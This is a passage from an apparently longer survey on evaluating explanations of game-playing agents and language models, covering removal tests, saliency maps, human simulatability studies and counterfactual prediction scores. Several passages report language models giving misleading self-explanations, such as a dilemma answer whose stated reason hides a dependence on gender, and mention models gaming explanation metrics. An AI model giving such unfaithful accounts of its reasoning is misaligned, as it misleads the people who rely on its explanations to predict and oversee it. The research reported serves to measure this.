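Other explanations mark moments in a run instead of parts of an image. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2023) trains a second network that, at each step, either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. This network learns to replace as many actions as it can while keeping the agent's total reward about the same. The explanation marks the remaining steps as critical.

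To test such an explanation, they use a procedure from an earlier method called EDGE:

1. Record a run of L steps and rank the steps by importance.
2. Take the top 10 to 40 percent and find the longest unbroken stretch among them, of length l.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to that stretch, take random actions for l steps, and then let the agent finish the run.
4. Measure d, the change in total reward, and compare it with d_max, the largest change possible.

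The score is

log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L).

A higher score is better, but EDGE used the opposite sign, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which sign each one uses. *RICE* (2024), which uses critical steps to retrain agents, keeps the formula but picks the fixed-width window of the run with the highest average importance.

The second term strongly favors short stretches. Suppose that in a run of 500 steps, random actions over a stretch of 50 change the reward by half the maximum. The score is log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. A single step that changes the reward by 1 percent of the maximum gets the same score, log(0.01/0.002). Reporting the reward change and the length of the stretch separately would be clearer. If the reward doesn't change, the score is minus infinity, so an average over many runs depends on how the researchers treat runs with that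 score.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues tested their method, StateMask, on ten games, with 500 runs of each agent, and it scored higher than three alternatives in all of them. In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, they attacked each agent at the 10 percent of steps that a given method ranked most important. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 84.9 points when the steps were chosen using StateMask and by 63.0 using EDGE, but by only 0.4 using the agent's own estimates of future reward. StateMask clearly finds moments when the agent's actions matter.

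In Pong, the critical steps are those when the ball approaches the agent's paddle. But an agent that steers by the opponent's paddle also has to be in the right place when the ball arrives, so its critical steps would probably look much the same. An accurate list of critical steps can therefore leave this flaw completely hidden, because it shows when the agent's choices matter but not what they depend on.

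Cheng, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also miss important steps when their opposite effects cancel out. If the soldier loses one farmer through a blunder and saves another ten steps later, randomizing both moments may leave the total reward unchanged.

### Inputs the agent has never met

The main objection to removal tests is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything the agent has seen, such as a gray square drawn over a skeleton. Atrey and colleagues argue that the network's response to such an image may not be well defined, because training did not push it toward any particular response. If the soldier stops attacking when a gray square appears, it may have needed to see the skeleton, or the square itself may have disrupted its behavior.

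One precaution is to check whether deleting random patches of the same size causes as much change. This helps, but deleting a whole character may disturb the network more than deleting a patch of grass, even if the character is irrelevant to the decision. Another remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with the features already removed, as in ROAR, a procedure Shanklin and colleagues mention. The altered inputs are then familiar, but the retrained model is no longer the original agent. If the retrained model manages without the skeleton, the task can be done without it, but the original agent may still have relied on it.

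Tests of critical steps have an advantage, because the game itself produces every state. But random actions can lead to states that the agent rarely visits, and the lost reward then reflects both the importance of the original steps and the agent's poor recovery. The problem is probably worst for robots. In one of the games in *StateMask*, the agent controls a running humanoid by choosing 17 numbers at each step, and random values would make it stumble at almost any moment. Every explanation method has this problem, so a comparison between methods is more informative than any single score.

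### Letting the game redraw the screen

Atrey and colleagues proposed changing the game's internal state instead of the picture. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object and the value of every counter. After a change, the game draws the new screen with its usual drawing routine, so the agent never sees an edited image.

They distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters pixels but not the game's state. A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept under study intact, as when researchers shift a wall of bricks sideways and its gap moves with it. A "fat-hand" change accidentally alters the concept as well. Most saliency methods make distortions, but claims about an agent's strategy usually concern concepts, so semantics-preserving changes test those claims better.

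A screen drawn by the game is a possible input, but it may be unfamiliar to the agent. For example, an agent that always digs through the same part of a wall may never have seen a gap elsewhere. Testing the agent on that screen is still worthwhile for someone who wants to know whether it learned a general strategy or a habit tied to one place.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Before running their own tests, Atrey and colleagues examined how other researchers used saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims based on the maps. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they went on to explain its behavior. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support.

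One of the three used additional runs of the game, and the other two changed the scene. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers suspected that the agent had memorized positions, so they added a pellet next to its usual route. The agent passed the pellet without collecting it. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangle of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Both experiments supported the original suspicion.

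Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent in Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues doubt that any experiment could refute this. They recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: a named object is highlighted, so the agent has learned a stated representation, which leads to a stated behavior. They tested three claims in this form on agents trained with the algorithm A2C.

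In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the tunnel caused the highlighting, the highlighting should follow when the tunnel moves. When researchers shifted the bricks and tunnel, the highlighting grew weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The highlighting evidently depended on location. The map is therefore not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but the agent may still do so, since the test didn't measure where it sent the ball.

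In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the map of the agent highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward differed in each case, usually because it died early, but the highlighting on the score hardly changed.

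For maps made by masking objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four kinds of tampering. Even at the highest correlation, one change accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation in the other. The main text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four, so the relationship is better described as weak than as absent. Part of the correlation may be artificial, because when an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero and held its reward constant for the remaining steps, which can make the two changes move together.

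Changing the score did affect the agent, as the map indicated. But the map could not show which changes would do harm or what the network used the score for.

Saliency maps for an agent playing Amidar seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close to the player, as if the agent were watching for collisions. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, and none were statistically significant.

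The impression had some support in maps made by blurring. All five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close, with correlations between distance and salience ranging from −0.19 to −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant relationship in the expected direction, and it was weak. Something else that varies with distance during ordinary play probably produced most of the pattern, and recorded games alone could not have separated its effect from that of distance.

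Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for establishing them. Their evidence comes from one type of agent and two games that behave predictably, and they describe their choice of model as arbitrary. But later work supports their conclusion. In Pong, researchers also had to alter the game to confirm a flaw that the heat maps had not revealed. In other experiments, people misread saliency maps when they tried to identify an agent's goal.

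Researchers still use removal tests. The 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues covers tests on features, time steps and training data. It also covers the reverse test, in which researchers remove what the explanation marks as unimportant and expect the agent's performance not to drop. Shanklin and colleagues add that solving the problem of unfamiliar inputs would make a measure more reliable but would not show that it makes the right comparison.

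### Improvement after repair

Some researchers judge an explanation by acting on it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain a language model's bad answers by tracing them to training data, which consist of pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. For each bad answer, their method finds a set of nearby pairs that together reproduce the answer's internal features. They then reverse those pairs' effect on the reward model, the network that scores answers during training, and use the changed reward model to train the language model further on the prompts it had answered badly.

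On those prompts, the repaired models beat the unrepaired ones in 68.6 to 81.3 percent of comparisons, judged by reward models and by GPT-4. Liu, Xu and colleagues take this as proof that the explanation has high fidelity. The repair also seems to work on new dialogue prompts, where it raised one model's win rate against an earlier version from 68.3 to 76.4 percent. But these results measure how useful the whole procedure is, and extra training on the prompts that went wrong might help no matter which data the explanation had named. To credit the explanation, researchers would need to compare the repaired model with one repaired the same way but based on randomly chosen data.

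*RICE* includes a control of this kind for game-playing and other agents. Its method resumes training partly from the critical states that an explanation marks, with a bonus for exploring new states. The control replaces those critical states with states picked at random from the agent's own runs. The average final rewards for five of the eight tasks were as follows.

| Task | Before repair | Random states | Marked states |
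|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Malware mutation | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defense | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |

Random states improved the agent in seven of the eight tasks, all but network defense. In HalfCheetah they produced 94 percent of the gain that the marked states did, so a researcher who compared only the scores before and after would have credited the explanation with an improvement that was almost entirely achievable without it. Random states produced only 21 percent of the gain in autonomous driving, where most of the improvement depended on using the marked states.

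Even that difference is evidence of usefulness for training, which the survey by Cheng and colleagues lists separately from fidelity. The states an agent can learn the most from may not be the ones its earlier reward depended on. A perfectly accurate explanation can also fail this test if it identifies a fault that the repair method cannot fix.

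## Simulatability: can a person predict the next action?

Fidelity scores and removal tests involve no readers, so they can't show whether an explanation helps anyone understand the agent. In a simulatability test, people study explanations of an agent's behavior and then predict its next action in new states. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of language models, calls this "forward simulation" and uses "counterfactual simulation" for counterfactual prediction.

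### Only the gain counts

Suppose people who have read explanations of the soldier predict 80 percent of its moves, while a second group that has only watched the soldier play predicts 78 percent. The explanations have added 2 points, which is the simulation gain. The other 78 points don't measure the explanations, because people can score that high without them.

Researchers also have to withhold explanations of the test decisions from participants, because an explanation of a decision often reveals the decision. LIME, for example, approximates a model near one input with a short weighted sum, and a participant can tell from the total which output the model probably chose.

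Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a test with both controls. They used two classifiers, one that judged movie reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
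4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without explanations of those inputs.

The gain is the change in accuracy between the two rounds of prediction. Participants had to answer every question, so a method could not score well by covering only a few easy cases. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so participants could not score well just by giving the correct answer. The equivalent for an agent is to include states in which it plays badly, because otherwise anyone who knows the game will score well.

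Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but some of it could come from practice, because participants also see the examples and try the questions a second time. A separate group that repeats every step without explanations would show how much practice contributes.

The explanations did little to improve predictions. Thirty-two students took the tests, which covered five explanation methods. In the forward test, they correctly predicted 69.7 percent of outputs before seeing explanations. LIME raised this by 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and three of the five methods lowered it slightly. None of these changes was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal pooled the forward and counterfactual tests, LIME did improve accuracy on the income classifier, by 11.3 points. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned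 when they had to predict, so the score partly measures memory.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

Explanations in words often concern a single decision, and researchers may want to know how much they help with that decision. "The soldier attacks because a skeleton is next to a farmer" makes the prediction trivial. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They test for it by giving an observer the explanation without the input. If the observer can still predict the output, the explanation leaks. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and nonleaking explanations and take the plain average of the two:

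LAS = ½ (gain with leaking explanations + gain with nonleaking explanations).

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and these raise the observer's accuracy from 60 to 100 percent. The other ten are misleading and lower it from 60 to 50 percent. The ordinary gain is 35 points, but the adjusted gain is only 15.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On a set of common-sense questions, the observer (a language model) predicted 92.3 percent of one model's answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1 percent of people's answers when given theirs. After adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

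Leakage is not a fault in itself, because a good reason for an action usually implies the action. By the same test, about 85 percent of the human explanations for these questions leaked, as did about 97 percent of those for a second task. Gyevnar and Towers make the related point that testing whether people can predict an agent's next action rules out explanations that state the action, although some users need those explanations. The adjustment keeps leaking explanations but stops them from dominating the score. The drawback is that a handful of nonleaking explanations, ten in the example above, can determine half of the score.

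### Tests on game-playing agents

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested how well 120 people could predict the actions of an agent that plays StarCraft II. The paper's explanations come from a hand-drawn causal graph that links the agent's actions to their effects and to its rewards. Participants watched five clips and could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new clips without explanations and chose what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" one point and a wrong answer none.

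The group with causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, and the group with no explanations averaged 8.53. Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8, so the second group did barely better than that. When Madumal and colleagues gave no credit for "I don't know", the averages were 10.90 and 8.47, or 68 and 53 percent correct, a gain of 15 percentage points. People given a more detailed graph, which included the agent's smaller actions, averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than having no explanation.

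A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added to each explanation the later action that the current one makes possible, such as training marines in order to attack. Ninety people each saw three scenarios, one of them without explanations. When the agent was fighting an enemy base, participants predicted 38 percent of its actions without explanations and 60 percent with the new explanations. In a rescue mission the figures were 62 and 80 percent. The largest gain, from 46 to 81 percent, came in a cooperative building task, but there participants had to say what they themselves would do next. That measures whether explanations help people work with an agent, not whether they can predict it.

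Other studies have weaker baselines. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) explains an agent's choice by showing a nearby state in which it would choose differently. The method looks for states that the agent can reach in a few steps. In the user study, the agent moves around a small grid, chops down trees and walls, and tries to shoot a dragon. Participants studied ten explained states for each of two agents and then predicted actions in ten new states without explanations. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's explanations were right 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent for the 58 people who had seen an older method's explanations. The difference is statistically significant, but no group went without explanations, so the simulation gain of either method is unknown and could be negative.

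*CausalXRL* (2026) includes a control group, but only that group could look back at earlier states of the game. The explained group instead had causal diagrams in front of them while predicting the agent's plan, so any difference in accuracy combines the effect of the diagrams with the effect of losing the game's history.

### Agreement and human prediction in the same study

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) measured both how well its explanation system matched an agent and how well people predicted that agent. The system has one extra network for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object. Each network learns how strongly its source influences each possible action. The system then compares the agent's route with the one a user expected and describes the difference, for example that the lower route passes near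 dangerous blue obstacles.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the networks' outputs into a choice of action and measured how often it matched the agent's. Subtracting the negative influences from the positive ones matched the agent 72 percent of the time, and a trained classifier matched it 76 percent. They call this agreement faithfulness, but it is the same kind of measure as the fidelity of a surrogate policy.

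In the human test, 81 people in four groups of about 20 predicted whether the agent would go up or down on three maps. Everyone got the first map wrong, because the researchers decided which objects were dangerous only after each participant had answered. On the next two maps, 85.7 percent of people with the new explanations (roughly 18 people) got both answers right, compared with 55.0 percent of people without explanations (roughly 11). The new explanations were not significantly better than two other kinds, a heat map of expected reward (63.2 percent) and a comparison of average expected rewards (66.7 percent).

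On the individual maps, people with the new explanations were right 90 and 95 percent of the time, well above the system's 72 percent agreement with the agent. The figures differ because the agreement figure covers choices all over the environment, while the human test covers only two choices between paths. A participant who has learned that blue objects are dangerous can get both right. The human scores therefore show that the explanations conveyed this fact, but not that they would be right elsewhere.

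### What the score mixes together

Whether a reader's prediction is correct depends on the truth of the explanation and on the reader's ability to apply it. Suppose an agent has two possible actions. The explanation implies the right one in a share q of states, and the reader correctly works out what it implies in a share r. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader's accuracy is

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r),

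where the second term covers cases in which the errors cancel out. A long decision tree with q = 0.95 and r = 0.60 gives an accuracy of 59 percent. A one-line rule with q = 0.75 and r = 0.98 gives 74 percent. The less truthful explanation wins by 15 points.

The StarCraft II results suggest that this loss can be large. In the scenario with the enemy base, the decision tree behind the explanations predicted 97.4 percent of the agent's actions, but people given the explanations predicted 60 percent. Researchers could locate the loss by scoring each answer twice, once against the agent and once against the explanation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) draws this distinction in its definition of forward simulation, where a user's prediction may match either the AI or the simpler model that explains it.

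The score can also depend little on whether explanations are true. In a separate evaluation on the dragon game, Gajcin and Dusparic checked whether the agent would take the stated action in the alternative states. It did so in all of RACCER's states but in only 58 percent of the older method's. Yet people who learned from the older method predicted actions only 5 points less accurately. The user study used a small selection of states, so a smaller share of its explanations may have been false, but participants evidently got much of their accuracy from other sources.

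One likely source is the assumption that the agent plays sensibly. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, show what happens when this assumption fails. In their strategy game, an agent repeatedly chooses which quarter of the map to attack, so a random guess is right 25 percent of the time. They divided 124 people into four groups. One saw bars showing the agent's estimates of each type of future reward, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw neither. Each person predicted 14 decisions and saw any explanation only after answering.

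When the agent attacked a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, none of the four groups did better than guessing. On one of these decisions, everyone in the group that saw only reward bars was wrong. On another, 77 percent of participants were wrong, typically because they expected the agent to attack a tank that was weak or threatened a friendly unit. People who reason well from a false assumption can be wrong almost every time, which is worse than guessing at random and being right a quarter of the time.

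The bars showed the agent's actual estimates, so the explanations were not inaccurate. For three other decisions, the group that saw both kinds of explanation had the lowest accuracy, and the group that saw neither had the highest. Some people who saw both tried to take everything into account and complained of confusion. Their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

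The same group gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than the group without explanations. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent's estimates wrongly included penalties for harming friendly units when it was attacking enemies. The agent almost never attacked friendly units anyway, so noticing this flaw would do little to improve a participant's score at predicting its next action. Those eight descriptions are more useful than the prediction scores for finding hidden defects.

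A false account can also lead to correct predictions. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had a language model explain agents that search rooms, clear rubble and rescue victims. One agent ignored the rubble and the victims and followed a fixed route. When the language model received the relevant path through a decision tree that copied this agent, it identified the strategy 80 percent of the time but predicted only 40 percent of next actions. When it received examples of the agent's moves instead, it identified the strategy 5 percent of the time but predicted 65 percent of next actions. It had picked up a north-south pattern in the moves but not the reason for them. The samples were small and the observer was a model, but a person could easily predict actions from a pattern without understanding the strategy.

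Some actions are also easy to guess. For four of the 14 decisions in the study by Anderson and colleagues, at least 75 percent of the people who saw no explanation predicted correctly. Gajcin and Dusparic had to change how they selected states because their original procedure produced mostly states in which the agent should shoot. The number of options also affects how often a guess is right. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares Anderson's game, which has four options, with a game that has 144. A correct guess is far less likely with 144 options, but a near miss also counts as an error if researchers score only exact matches.

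Prediction accuracy is weak evidence that people understand an agent's goal. Gajcin and Dusparic studied two agents, one that kept costs low and one that finished quickly. Participants who saw RACCER's explanations predicted 76.2 percent of actions correctly. But when asked which agent suited a user who wanted low costs or a quick finish, they chose correctly only 53.2 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Participants who saw the older method's explanations chose correctly 58.6 percent of the time, which was not significantly different.

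### Ratings of helpfulness

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing them, but their answers are a poor guide. In another part of their study, Zhang, Guo and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of explanations and collected 1,106 answers about which was more helpful for understanding the agent. One method gave the language model only examples of the agent's moves, and about half of its explanations contained invented facts or faulty reasoning. These did no worse in the comparisons than the method's explanations without such errors. Participants either missed the errors or didn't mind them, even though they had some means of checking because they could see what the agent did afterwards.

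Ratings on a scale have similar problems to these preferences between pairs. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's output, and found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings made better predictions. For text, an increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve accuracy. Hase and colleagues found that the best predictor of crowdworkers' ratings was leakage, which is when an explanation gives away the answer. People seem to like such explanations even when they learn nothing else from them.

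Ratings can also miss a real improvement. In the first StarCraft II study, people with causal explanations predicted the agent better than people without them, but did not rate their understanding significantly higher. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people would be willing to read an explanation.

### Models in place of people

Human tests are expensive. Hase and colleagues needed 1,800 responses to check less than 1 percent of their data by hand, so they used a language model as the observer for the rest. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen et al., 2022) instead trains an algorithm on the information a participant would receive, then tests it on the question the participant would answer. Chen and colleagues compared its accuracy with human results, including those of Hase and Bansal, to check that it does better with the explanations that help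 people than with the others.

Such an algorithm tests whether the explanations contain usable information. If it can't predict the agent even after extensive training, people probably can't either. Its success is less informative, because some of the main reasons people failed don't apply to it, such as forgetting the examples, running out of time or getting confused by two charts at once.

A model observer that matches people on average can also differ from them on individual items. Hase and colleagues checked this by having three of the researchers act as the observer for 600 items. The correlation between the model's gain and the humans' gain on each item was only 0.29. Explanations that confused the model often didn't confuse the humans, and the humans could sometimes predict an answer without the explanation when the model couldn't.

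Language models share some human assumptions. In the rescue task, both the language model and the human participants tended to expect an agent to clear rubble as soon as it found any, but some agents explored every room first. When a situation fitted both strategies, the language model never identified the exploring strategy unless it had the path from the decision tree. A model that shares people's mistaken assumptions may be a realistic stand-in for them, but researchers can't know that it shares a particular assumption without testing people as well.

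The risk grows if developers optimize explanations for a model observer. Hase and colleagues tried this, with a penalty for leakage. In one case the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.6 to 75.2 percent, but only one of four changes in the adjusted gain was statistically significant. They warn that such training may widen the gap between what a model and a person can learn from the same explanation. An explanation could then score well by carrying signals that only another model can use.

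## Counterfactual prediction: what the agent would do in a changed situation

In a counterfactual prediction test, researchers change a feature of the situation, an observer who has the explanation predicts what the agent will do, and the researchers run the agent to check. For example, the observer might predict what the soldier would do if there were no farmers on the map. This is harder than guessing the soldier's next move in the unchanged situation, which someone can often do after watching it for an hour, even without understanding it.

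A well-chosen change to the situation can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior in ordinary play. For example, deleting the farmers would help show whether a soldier is protecting them or hunting skeletons.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the test for explanations in words. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. The explanation was factually correct but misleading about GPT-4, because a reader would expect the model to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, and it answered the opposite.

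Let e be the explanation of a model's output on some input, and let x′ be a changed input. The reader infers an output h(x′) from e, or infers nothing if e doesn't settle the matter. C\* is the set of changed inputs that e does settle, and o(x′) is the model's actual output. Then

precision = (1/|C\*|) Σ 1{h(x′) = o(x′)}, summed over x′ in C\*

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two different inputs in C\*.

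Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that are right. Generality is high when the explanation applies to inputs that differ a lot from one another, for instance in the words they contain.

A vague explanation can have high precision, meaning that most of its predictions are correct, and still be little help in predicting what the agent will do. Suppose researchers change the soldier's state in ten ways, and each time it either attacks or holds its position. One explanation is that the soldier attacks whenever a skeleton is within three tiles of a farmer and otherwise holds. It gives a prediction in all ten cases and is right in eight, so its precision is 80 percent. Another explanation is that the soldier responds to serious threats. It gives a prediction only in the two cases where a skeleton is about to kill the soldier, and it is right in both, so its precision is 100 percent.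 But a reader with the second explanation has to toss a coin in the other eight cases and will get about six of the ten right, compared with eight for a reader with the first.

Generality doesn't fully solve this problem, because generality measures how varied the settled cases are, not how many there are. If one of the two threats occurs on the bridge and the other deep in the woods, the vague explanation may score well on generality too. Researchers should also report the share of changes that an explanation settles.

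*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual prediction to free text. Nobody can predict a summary word for word, so the researchers split each explanation into separate points and counted how many appeared in the model's new output. For news summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 81 to 89 percent, depending on whether the model explained before or after writing. For medical advice, it was 51 to 59 percent. Generality was also higher for news.

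Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe their behavior better on tasks that need a skill than on tasks that need knowledge. But in the news prompt, they told the model to keep its explanations abstract and warned of a heavy penalty for being too specific. One of their examples is that a summary should include the key event, which anyone would expect. The medical explanations included particular symptoms and treatments, so more details could be wrong. The study had no group of readers who saw no explanations, so we can't tell how much of the high precision for news came from stating the obvious.

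Changing an explanation's length can also influence such scores. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* examines the trade-off between concise and comprehensive self-explanations across 75 models, and how far models could game the metrics.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no factual questions and on choosing the better of two replies. Precision was 77 to 84 percent on the first task and 85 to 93 percent on the second, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Explanations written before the answer were about as precise as those written afterwards. As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent, so the measure can at least detect very bad explanations.

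Across different explanations of the same answer, plausibility and precision were almost uncorrelated (about 0.02 at most), while different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behavior any easier to predict.

### How much an explanation adds

Precision gives an explanation credit for predictions that the reader could have made without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with normalized simulatability gain:

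NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without).

A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. The numerator is the simulation gain, and the denominator is the largest possible gain. A rise from 80 to 85 percent gives an NSG of 25 percent, while a rise from 60 to 65 percent gives 12.5 percent.

They tested 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The questions include whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon quit, and whom a car should hit in an unavoidable accident. The two questions in a pair usually differ in one or two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five language models, including some of the 18, served as observers. These observers saw the first question, the model's answer and the second question, and predicted the model's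 answer to the second question both with and without the model's explanation of its first answer.

Explanations helped observers predict every model, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The average NSG ranged from 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent on a diabetes dataset. Part of the remaining gap comes from models answering the same question inconsistently, which no explanation could fix. This inconsistency limited NSG for Qwen3-32B to 77.8 percent, but the measured value was 35.6 percent.

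Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much as the model's own. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

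The advantage of self-explanations is consistent but small. With explanations from other models, NSG was still between 28.0 and 33.2 percent, or 88 to 95 percent of what self-explanations achieved. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that a different capable model could supply. Some of that information may still be true of the model being explained, since different models may decide such cases similarly.

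In 5.8 to 15.1 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call this "egregious unfaithfulness" in a LessWrong summary and describe such explanations as highly misleading in the conference paper. The highest rate came from a very small model, and the larger models had rates of about 6 to 9 percent. Some of these cases may have been so hard that the observers would probably have been wrong even without the explanation.

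Other explanations are misleading. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The explanation never mentioned gender, so a reader who believed it would have wrongly predicted that the model would go straight again.

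NSG is an average, so a good score doesn't rule out failures like this one in the cases that matter most. The models also had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question how faithfulness in such harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model has an incentive to mislead.

### Editing an agent's state

The test works much the same way for an agent in an environment. Researchers take a state s and an explanation of the agent's action there, choose a change to s, and work out which action the explanation implies in the changed state s′. They then build s′, run the policy on it and compare π(s′) with the predicted action. If the policy is partly random, they have to run it many times and compare action frequencies.

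In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind called CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. It uses Crafter, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three agents with different rewards, so that one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is therefore not enough to predict what a particular agent will do.

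The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a user's question, such as why the agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword. An explanation system answers the question, and a language model writes five hypotheses from the answer. Each hypothesis consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the state and the action the claim implies the agent will take after the edit. The benchmark then applies each edit and runs the agent. The score, called simulation faithfulness, is the share of predicted actions that match what the agent does.

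A language model without any explanation tools scored 0.14. The best existing system, a dashboard that displays the output of several tools, scored 0.20. A new method called FAX scored 0.46. It drafts an explanation, splits it into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent, mostly by editing the state. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. When Kim and colleagues replaced these tests with a general instruction to reflect on the draft, the score fell to 0.18, so rewriting alone doesn't account for the improvement. Every method based on a language model scored close to the maximum for fluency, including those whose predictions were wrong more than 80 percent of the time.

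The comparison somewhat favors FAX because FAX prepares its explanations with the same operation the benchmark uses to grade them. If FAX finds that removing iron leaves the agent's action unchanged, it can include this in the explanation, and the evaluator may then test the same edit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation limited to a few simple, tested behaviors may face easier tests than a broader one, and they suggest adding a fixed set of test states that doesn't depend on the explanation. They also did not give a competing method the same number of extra queries to the agent. No people took part. Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

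The same study shows that a test score can reflect knowledge of the task rather than knowledge of the model. Kim and colleagues also explained classifiers trained on three familiar datasets on diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. The evaluator predicted whether an edit would raise or lower the classifier's estimated probability, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, slightly more than FAX at 0.70. It presumably knew that high blood glucose goes with diabetes, which the classifier had also learned from the data.

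To check this, they removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. On the reoffending data, the score of the language model without access to the classifiers fell from 0.78 to 0.54, little better than guessing. Its average over the three datasets also fell, although the paper gives the new value as 0.60 in one place and 0.68 in another. FAX, which could query the new classifiers, averaged 0.71. A high score on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes a particular model.

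This matters for the NSG results, which come from similar datasets. The diabetes dataset that Kim and colleagues used also has the highest average NSG. Subtracting the observer's accuracy without an explanation removes some of the credit for general knowledge, but an explanation can still help by reminding the observer of such knowledge. Such reminders would also explain why explanations from other models worked almost as well.

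### Impossible states and long plans

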